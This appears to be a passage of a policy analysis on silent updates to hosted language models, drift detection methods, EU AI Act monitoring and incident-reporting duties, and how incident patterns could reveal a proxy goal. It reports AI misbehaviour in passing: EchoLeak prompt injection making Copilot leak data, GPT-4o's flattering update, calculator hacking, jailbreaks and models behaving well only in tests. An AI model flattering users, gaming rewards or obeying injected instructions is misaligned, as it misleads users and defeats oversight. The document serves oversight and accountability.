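These examples are invented, but similar changes have happened. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents that year in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three bugs at Anthropic in 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and some answers contained stray characters, although customers had not changed how they called the model.

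*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that the provider does not disclose for a specific named version and date. By this definition, an undisclosed change to a filter is a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

### Aliases and snapshots

A family name such as "GPT-5" denotes a product line. An alias is a name that customers can call and the provider can point at a new version. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. A snapshot identifier, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", is supposed to denote one fixed version. Of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five have documented snapshot identifiers that customers can pin, and only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

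Pinning a snapshot does not hold everything in the table constant. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Anthropic makes the firmest promise of stability but excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings from it. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic returned its Fable 5 model to service with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. OpenAI states that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can change the same model's output.

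Facchini calls such changes version drift, because the name still refers to the same model but the provider delivers it differently. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model itself. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

### The first well-known measurement

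*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks and found that the share of generated code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this result reflected formatting more than programming ability. The June version often added marks that make a chat window display text as code, and the test counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct. Chauvin and colleagues add that the two versions were openly different, so the study did not show a provider changing a fixed version. It still showed how an update can break a product, since a customer's program that ran the output directly would also have failed.

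### A fairness audit repeated after a year

Facchini tested whether an audit result lasts for a year, the period for which New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software. In each call, a language model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. Each run tested 216 profiles 25 times each. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

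Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old identifier a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the host Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's model from the service Facchini had used.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. In 2026, with identical prompts, it gave them €12,966 more. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. In 2025, the model also favored French names over white American ones by 0.30 standard deviations, but this preference had disappeared by 2026.

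A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly once Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the independent units and corrected for testing nine effects. The audit is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weaker evidence that the preference for elite universities shrank. That preference was 0.38 standard deviations in October, so it was at least fairly stable over five weeks. The cause is unknown, partly because the 2025 records omit the name of the model that actually answered.

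Relying on an old audit after switching to a successor model could be more misleading. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. With the successor, the gap in amounts fell to €9,403, which an audit of amounts alone would have shown as an improvement, but the gap in funding rates rose to 33 percentage points.

The 2025 results still correctly predicted the direction of the bias. On the original pitch, all sixteen runs, with models from five providers, favored elite founders. Facchini therefore suggests auditing whole classes of models for biases they share. This would not help with a flaw found in only one version.

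Customers may also have little time to repeat an audit before a provider retires a model. Providers promise between zero and six months' notice, and Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the audit, although their usual policy is six months.

### Matching a model to its safety evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall studied whether an outsider can tell whether a published safety evaluation describes the model now in service. They scored nine model providers on 29 questions, using public documents, terms of use and ordinary access to the models. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

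Seven of the nine providers publish quantitative safety results, but none lets outsiders confirm that a response came from the version it evaluated. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, has detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic comes closest because it names a fixed version that customers can call, but customers still have to trust that Anthropic is using the same weights, system prompt and filters as in the evaluation.

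Six of the nine also have terms that prohibit benchmarking or that could discourage it, such as a ban on using the service to develop competing products.

It is technically possible to link a test more closely to a specific model version. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash (a code calculated from its contents) and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but they can specify exactly which one they tested.

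One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. A score of zero means only that public information is missing, since a provider may keep exact internal records that it could show to a notified body.

### How outsiders detect a change

Without such records, an outsider can compare a model's answers over time. Asking the same question twice is not enough, because language models choose their words partly at random. Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities instead. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their test has five steps:

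1. Send the model the single letter "x" many times. Each time, request one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Average each token's log probability over an earlier set of answers, and again over a later set of the same size.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences to get a statistic *S*. If one token moves from −0.5 to −0.9 and another from −1.8 to −1.6, *S* is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3.
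4. Pool all the answers, divide them at random into two equal groups, and recalculate *S*. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often the random divisions give an *S* at least as large as the real one. This share is the *p*-value. If it is very small, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

In laboratory tests on altered copies of five open models, this method could often detect a single step of additional training. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. However, the method needs log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, only 23% of working endpoints (each a single model served by a single host) returned them.

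The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. With hourly tests, a *p*-value threshold of 5% would have produced about 227 false alarms a day even if no endpoint had changed. The researchers therefore reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. None of the 37 was at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the suspected changes were real, or how many smaller changes the strict threshold missed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

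*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. With randomness switched off, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On these prompts, small numerical variations make it alternate between the two, and even a slight change to the model can break the near-tie.

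The number of answers determines how often such a test gives a false alarm. If an unchanged model gives each of two tokens half the time, three answers will all be the same 25% of the time. Ten answers will all be the same 0.2% of the time, but they cost more than three times as much. Even with ten, an hourly test would raise about 17 false alarms a year. The researchers combined three answers to each of up to five prompts, tested daily, and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. In 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model.

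### False alarms and delay

Each alarm may lead to an expensive investigation, and staff who receive too many false ones may start to ignore them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the choice as a stopping rule. After each answer *t*, the monitor updates a statistic *Wₜ* and raises an alarm at

*τ* = min{*t* : *Wₜ* > *b*}.

A higher threshold *b* gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

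A classic choice for *Wₜ* is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose a hospital's appointment assistant normally fails in 1% of cases, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 5%. The sum starts at 0. Each failure adds ln(5) = 1.61 and each success subtracts ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.04, but the sum never falls below 0. With *b* = 5, the alarm comes on average about 120 answers after such a rise, but the rule guarantees an average of at least 148 answers between false alarms. With *b* = 10, the average delay doubles to about 240 answers, while this minimum rises to about 22,000. The hospital must also be able to recognize each failure soon after it happens.

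### Whether a detected change matters for safety

The CUSUM example tracks failures directly, but a change in a model's response to "x" could come from new graphics chips, a software update or harmful retraining. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a superficial change in how the host divided text into tokens. An alarm is therefore a reason to test the behavior that matters. A test with "x" could also miss an important update, such as the removal of a filter that acts only on requests about weapons.

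*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes one test for changes in a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests. The test has 30 questions on whether a model declines power or resources it does not need and 30 on whether it accepts human oversight, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. A second model classifies the answers as aligned or not, and the tester compares the share of aligned answers before and after a change to the model.

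Each version answers every question twice. The two sets of answers from one version should differ only by chance, so this null test shows how much noise to expect. The tester can then calculate the minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time and equals 2.8 standard errors. On the power and resource questions, the minimum detectable drift for the open model Qwen3.5-9B was about 3 percentage points with reasoning before answering and 6.5 to 8 points without it. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. When the instrument detects no change, it also reports how large a change it could have missed.

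One experiment compared a copy of Qwen trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the first copy's rate of aligned answers to questions about power and resources was 1.2 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. A provider that shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose behavior that earlier tests missed, without changing the weights.

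These were deliberate changes to a small model, so they do not show how often ordinary updates have such effects. The paper also cites a test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who queried the same model name twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior reversed between the two tests.

### The case for updating quickly

Model providers have good reasons to change models already in use. Users keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and providers need to update the model to block them. New software or hardware can make a service faster or cheaper. Being able to change a model also lets a provider correct its own mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

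Advance notice of a security fix can alert attackers to a weakness that is still open. A full safety evaluation before every fix would leave users exposed while it ran. Customers who pin an old snapshot may also keep its weaknesses.

These are strong arguments against requiring detailed notice or approval before every change, but much weaker arguments for staying silent afterwards. Once a fix is in place, a provider can publish its date, the component it changed and the versions affected without describing the attack. Security is no reason to keep a change secret if all it does is save money.

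### Disclosure triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What activates it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark results or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
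| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, router, tool, tokenizer or reasoning budget | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

These duties would not determine whether an update legally requires a new conformity assessment. The component trigger, which would have covered the new filter on Fable 5, seems the easiest to apply because a provider normally knows when it has changed a filter. The list of components does not include serving precision, so coarser rounding of the weights would count only if it changed the model's behavior enough to activate another trigger.

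Bugs are harder to cover because a company cannot disclose a change it does not know about. Anthropic's bugs went undetected for weeks, according to the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues. A drift trigger could have exposed them earlier, but only if someone had been continuously running tests that included the affected kinds of requests.

The proposal does not set the thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. Providers might also tune their models to the reference tests, as carmakers did with the fixed emissions cycle. Changing the tests regularly or keeping some private would reduce this problem. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for researchers who benchmark models in good faith, because outsiders who check a provider's disclosures could otherwise break its terms.

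### Regression tests by customers

A customer can also run its own tests before adopting a new version. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the customer write down measurable requirements, which they call production contracts, and then group its tests by risk so that a good average cannot hide a serious failure in one group. A "compatibility gate" blocks the update if any group misses its threshold. For a programming assistant, the gate might require over 95% of database code to pass its tests, every structured output to have the right format, and no security violations.

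Small test sets make such gates unreliable. Suppose a gate requires at least 19 correct answers out of 20. A model that is right 97% of the time will fail it 12% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time will pass it 39% of the time. Larger sets reduce both errors but cost the customer more to run.

Chishti and colleagues tried the approach with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for logging in users and querying databases was fairly stable across models, but structured outputs changed more. Some models returned empty data or added explanations that the prompt had ruled out. Code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for one database task passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced update, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain it.

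A gate works best when the customer can keep using the old version while it tests the new one. If the customer calls an alias, or the provider changes a filter behind a snapshot, the new behavior may already be in use when the tests run. The customer can then change its prompts, switch to another model or suspend the product. Facchini recommends pinning a version where possible and recording which model answered each request. Customers should also save the exact test prompts and scoring rules, so they can tell a change in the model from a change in their own test.

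## Post-market monitoring duties and what they can detect

A customer's tests before an update can cover only the cases the customer thought to include. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to gather evidence from real use, a duty known as post-market monitoring. The legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* covers everything a provider does to review experience with its systems and identify any need for immediate correction.

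### From the plan to a recall

*Article 72* (European Commission edition) requires the provider to write a monitoring plan before the sale, as part of the technical documentation. After the sale, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the conformity assessment as fixing a baseline that monitoring then tracks. Monitoring is also key to handling the risks of systems that keep learning after sale, according to *Recital 155* (European Commission edition).

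Much of the data comes from logs. *Article 12*, in the Commission's edition, requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, but it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people in camera images. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A provider could use them to find false matches, but might not be able to tell how often the system misses someone, because the minimum does not include inputs that produced no match.

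*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors also miss failures in how people work with a system, such as confusion over who should check a result. In the Austin school-bus incident, for example, a log of the car's question and the remote employee's answer would not show why the employee answered incorrectly.

*Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. An employer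 may need a year to learn whether a new hire does the job well. If it kept logs for only six months, it would by then have deleted the record of how the software scored that person.

Under *Article 20* (Commission edition), a provider must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall its system if it has reason to believe the system does not comply. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authority.

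The authority can also act on its own. Under *Article 79*, in the Commission's edition, it must evaluate any system that it has sufficient reason to consider a risk. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and can ban or restrict the system if the company fails to act. The 2026 amending regulation gave these powers to the Commission's AI Office for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can also order the company to provide access to the system and preserve its data.

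### A voluntary template and uneven dates

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The amending regulation replaced that obligation with a duty to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties for Annex III systems apply. According to its recitals, the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organization.

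The Commission is still preparing the guidance. It has published a draft for the related duty to report serious incidents (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Without a binding list, one provider of hiring software could check a thousand decisions a month while a competitor only counted complaints, and both could call their plans proportionate.

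The provisions also start at different times. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the authority's powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The duties to keep logs, monitor use and correct faults are in the part of the Act that the amending regulation postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 72 is outside that part, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

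Even then, older systems with an unchanged design will be exempt from the monitoring duties, though the amending regulation sets a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private employer could therefore use an older hiring system for years while its provider had no duty under the Act to monitor it.

### Experience with medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, is more specific. As adopted in 2017, it requires manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to write periodic safety reports, every year for the riskier classes. Manufacturers must also report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain less serious incidents, using a method they set out in their monitoring plan. Article 72 of the AI Act has no such rule on reporting trends.

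American experience suggests that incident reports alone are a weak form of monitoring. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the adverse event reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had received for about 950 AI devices authorized between 2010 and 2023. It concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. One difficulty is that people can report only the events they notice. If the accuracy of software that reads scans falls from 94% to 90%, a radiologist may not recognize a malfunction from any single scan.

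Checking a model's predictions against outcomes can show that it performs worse than its supplier reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study compared the model's predictions with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis but still raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

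Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the move to a new hospital may not explain the whole gap. But researchers at one of Epic's customer hospitals discovered the problem because the hospital's records eventually showed which patients had sepsis.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A provider can monitor what goes into a system, what comes out and what actually happened. These kinds of data reveal different forms of distribution shift:

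| Data | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift | When available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as job applications | Yes | Usually | No | At once |
| Outputs, such as scores | If it moves the scores | Usually | No | At once |
| True outcomes, such as job performance | If it changes the error rate | Yes | Yes | Often after months or years |

The screening tool described earlier catches 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. It raises an alarm for 18% of patients when 10% are ill, and for 10.8% when 1% are ill. The provider would soon notice the drop in alarms, but could not tell from the alarms alone whether fewer patients were ill or the patients had changed in some other way.

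A pure concept shift leaves the outputs unchanged too, because a fixed system's outputs depend only on its inputs. True outcomes can reveal such a shift, but the provider often gets them for only some cases. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. If the software starts rejecting good applicants, its measured accuracy among those hired may not fall.

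Because outcomes come from real use, they can also expose a proxy goal or a model that behaves well only in tests, but only if the recorded outcome measures the intended goal. If hiring software favors people who resemble earlier hires, and managers favor the same people in their performance ratings, the ratings will make the software look accurate.

### How many labeled cases it takes

Suppose a system fails in 1% of cases and its provider wants to notice if the rate rises to 2%. The provider draws a random sample of *n* cases, establishes the correct answer for each and applies a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it needs about

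*n* = [1.645 · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ is the old failure rate and *p*₁ the new one. The constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is 792, or about 800 correctly labeled cases. An exact binomial calculation gives about 900. With 900 cases, the provider would expect 9 failures at the old rate and 18 at the new one, and would raise an alarm at 15.

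Detecting a doubling in the rate of a rare failure takes about 8/*p*₀ cases, where *p*₀ is the original rate. Detecting a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 would therefore take about 800,000 cases.

Labeling errors further increase the number of cases the provider needs. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of good results as failures, the observed failure rates are about 3% and 4% instead of 1% and 2%, and the provider needs about 2,050 cases instead of 800.

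Delay and missing labels matter even more. Let *v* be the number of cases the system handles each month, *s* the share the provider labels and *L* the number of months before an outcome is known. After a sudden rise in failures, collecting *n* labeled cases takes about *L* + *n*/(*v* · *s*) months, during which the system handles *v* · *L* + *n*/*s* cases. For a system with 2,000 cases a month, 800 labels take this long:

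| Labeling | Time needed | Cases handled by then | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, with no delay | 12 days | 800 | 8 |
| 10% of cases, with no delay | 4 months | 8,000 | 80 |
| 10% of cases, after a year | 16 months | 32,000 | 320 |

These figures assume a single test. A provider that tested a new batch every month at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no change. Keeping that chance to 5% over the year requires about 1,450 labeled cases per test instead of about 800.

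### A monitor that usually missed a small shift

Priye and colleagues built such a monitor for their certified gates and tested it on the artificial concept shifts described earlier, in which some correct answers became errors. The monitor tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints and labeled 5% of traffic. It used a stricter threshold at each checkpoint to limit false alarms overall. It detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

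If each probe was one request, the monitor had only about 100 labels. By the formula above, detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 7.5% takes about 540 labels even in a single test, so the low detection rate is unsurprising. A larger labeling budget would have helped. Priye and colleagues conclude that monitoring reacts too slowly to protect the traffic a system has already served.

### Who chooses the measurements

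The Act lets the provider decide the sample size, the labeling and the alarm threshold. The provider has something to lose from monitoring closely, because evidence that a system does not comply obliges the provider to correct it and can lead to a recall.

A provider can truthfully report that it found no significant change and still have missed a problem. If it tests 50 labeled cases each month at the 5% level, it has only about an 8% chance in any month of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. An authority could recognize this weakness more easily if the monitoring plan had to state the smallest change it would detect and how long detection would take. Article 72 requires neither figure, though the drift test for language models described earlier calculates the first.

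The provider also writes the plan before the sale, so it chooses measurements based on the failures it foresees then. It can add measurements later, but only if it suspects that something is missing.

Ferrario illustrates this with a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the model on new data. Hospital engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Clinicians find that the system's explanations have become useless in conversations with patients' families, but a plan that tracked only accuracy would miss this because accuracy stays stable.

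In Ferrario's example, the provider has sold licenses to twelve hospitals, and pooling their data could hide a local problem. Suppose the hospitals are equally busy and the failure rate at one of them rises from 1% to 5%. The pooled rate rises only to 1.33%, and detecting that increase takes about 6,100 labeled cases. Testing each hospital separately takes about 180 cases per hospital, or 2,160 in all, even with a stricter threshold to allow for twelve tests. The provider would also know which hospital to investigate.

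### Harm before the alarm

Monitoring detects a fault by counting failures, so some people have already been affected by the time it raises an alarm. In the slowest case in the table, 320 extra failures occur first. An employer may be able to reconsider an application that its software scored wrongly, but a hospital can't reverse a death caused by a missed diagnosis. If a single failure could kill many people, waiting for a statistically significant rise in failures would be unacceptable.

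A provider can limit the damage by expanding slowly. In the slowest case, where it labels 200 cases a month, it could restrict the system to 200 cases a month and label all of them. Collecting the labels would require the same work and still take 16 months, but the system would handle 3,200 cases in that time instead of 32,000, with about 32 extra failures instead of 320. Expanding slowly helps with faults that appear early, but it doesn't protect against a shift that begins after the system has reached full scale.

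### The case for monitoring despite its limits

Defenders of monitoring can reply that a test before sale can't include next year's applicants or show how people will respond once everyone uses the system. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of about 21, and the company could measure the error only by counting cases in real use. EU regulators also had to test cars already in use to find out what they emitted on the road. On this view, poor detection rates are a reason to pay for more labels.

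This reply is a convincing defense of collecting data from use, but it does not show that the provider has to collect it. The Michigan researchers evaluated Epic's model without being its provider, and outsiders have detected changes in hosted language models by querying them. But the Michigan team had both the model's predictions and the patients' records. With hosted hiring software, the provider may hold the scores while the employer holds the performance reviews. Article 26 requires the employer to inform the provider "where relevant", which does not clearly oblige it to report the outcome of every hire. The provider may therefore need a contract that requires the employer to share that data, agreed before the software scores any applicants.

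## Incident reports as evidence of a system pursuing another goal

A provider may need a contract to learn how its system's decisions turned out, but the law will require it to report the most serious harms even without one. These incident reports come from real use, so they could expose a wrong goal that tests before sale missed. But the harm alone may not reveal the goal, because a system competently pursuing a proxy goal can cause the same harm as one that made a mistake.

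### What triggers a report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, says the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

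The text adopted in 2024 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of law that affects people in several countries. The provider must then investigate. It may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authority. Like the monitoring duty, Article 73 will have no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027.

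The Commission's draft guidance interprets "incident or malfunction" broadly. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, a law firm's summary, gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior as examples. But unexpected behavior is reportable only if it leads to a listed harm.

A separate rule covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as the most capable language models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that this duty is already in force.

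The American rules for automated vehicles are more concrete. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes a standing order covering 106 named manufacturers and operators. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the driving system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days after learning of a crash to report it if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles that drive themselves, as opposed to those with Level 2 driver assistance, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes that require a tow truck, and many less serious crashes go into monthly reports. An allegation is enough to trigger the deadline, because NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh. It expects about 9,600 reports a year.

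In 2026, NHTSA declined to add near-misses or total mileage to its crash-reporting order. It argued that both would increase the burden on companies, and that it can request mileage when it investigates. The order counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact, so it did not require Waymo to report its 2025 school-bus violations, in which two aims had conflicted but the cars had hit nothing.

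### From a million uses to fifty reports

Consider again the delivery robot that learned to look for a red door instead of the right address. Suppose a fleet of such robots delivers medicines. In 99% of deliveries, both goals lead to the same house. In the rest, the red door belongs to a neighbor, and the robot leaves the medicine there. Usually the neighbor brings it over, but sometimes the patient goes without and falls ill. These invented numbers show how little of this might reach an authority:

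| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| All deliveries | | 1,000,000 |
| The two goals lead to different houses | 1% | 10,000 |
| The mistake causes visible harm | 10% | 1,000 |
| Someone reports the harm | 5% | 50 |

The robot failed every time the two goals diverged, yet fifty reports in a million deliveries, or one in 20,000, looks like a fairly good record. Each report describes medicine left at the wrong house, which most readers would take for a navigation fault.

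A fleet that looks for the right address but misreads 1% of house numbers would also make 10,000 wrong deliveries. With the same rates of harm and reporting, it would generate the same 50 reports. The count therefore can't distinguish the two fleets. Even if people reported every visible harm, each fleet would have 1,000 reports.

### What a pattern of failures can show

As in CoinRun, only cases in which the two goals lead to different actions are informative, and in those cases it matters which mistake the system makes. Suppose a misdelivered parcel could go to any of five neighboring houses, one of which has a red door. A robot that misreads house numbers will choose the red door in 20% of its mistakes, while one that looks for red doors will do so in perhaps 95%.

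Each mistake at a red door then multiplies the odds in favor of the red-door goal by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so three in a row multiply them by about 107. A mistake at any other door divides the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16. Fifty reports would be more than enough to tell whether the system has the red-door goal, but only if they recorded the door's color.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this kind of consistency in language models. They ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

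error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is the scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction. In models from 2025, this share rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones.

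These results suggest that many failures in long tasks are accidents, and that investigators should not expect a hidden goal behind most of them. A single incident report, such as one about a wrong delivery, can't show how much the system's behavior varies, so an investigator needs either many similar incidents or a way to run the same situation again.

Consistent mistakes alone do not establish that a system has a goal, because a fixed fault also produces them. If the robot's camera misreads white numbers on a red background, its mistakes will also cluster at red doors. The sequence of actions can help distinguish a goal from a fault. It is hard to explain by a misread number why a robot would pass the right house, go around a fence and cross the street to reach a red door, especially if it takes a different route to a red door each time. A better camera would help only if the cause is the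 misreading.

Reporting can also create a pattern that isn't in the robot's behavior. Suppose a newspaper story about red doors makes people sixteen times as likely to report mistakes there. The robot that misreads numbers still makes only 20% of its mistakes at red doors, but 80% of the reports will involve them.

An investigator who searches for a pattern after the fact will usually find one. If ten reports each record 1,000 features of the house, and each feature applies to half of all houses, chance alone will produce about one feature that all ten houses share. A pattern found this way is only a hypothesis, and the investigator should test it on new incidents.

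### What a report would need to contain

To support the inference that the robot was pursuing another goal, an incident report would have to describe the context, such as the color of the nearby doors, and the sequence of actions that led to the wrong house. It would also have to show that the robot had a better alternative. If roadworks blocked the way to the right address, the robot's choice is weak evidence about its goal.

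The provider would also need to count the uses that went well. Fifty mistakes at red doors are strong evidence of a red-door goal if the robot never delivered correctly with a neighbor's red door nearby, but that goal is a poor explanation if it did so 9,950 times. NHTSA's form includes a question about whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain and space for a narrative, but without mileage the reports can't show how often the same situation ended safely.

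*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that each incident report on an agent based on a language model identify the exact model and system version, the tools the agent could use, and settings such as the random seed. It also recommends that developers keep complete logs of prompts, reasoning, actions and tool responses, as well as a record of changes to each version, and provide them to investigators on request.

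Public incident databases contain almost none of this information because they depend on news stories and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same automated vehicle that could fall into the same category, even though unexpected braking led to one and a misidentified stop sign led to the other.

Ezell and colleagues also describe EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but they could not determine from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

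### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". The update had passed OpenAI's checks, and the company rolled it back within days, after users noticed the change. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including one to make better use of user feedback.

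These failures had a consistent direction. A model trying to help users and a model trying to win their approval would respond to a good plan in much the same way, but would respond differently to a bad one. A model that praises bad plans on many unrelated subjects could well have learned to seek approval.

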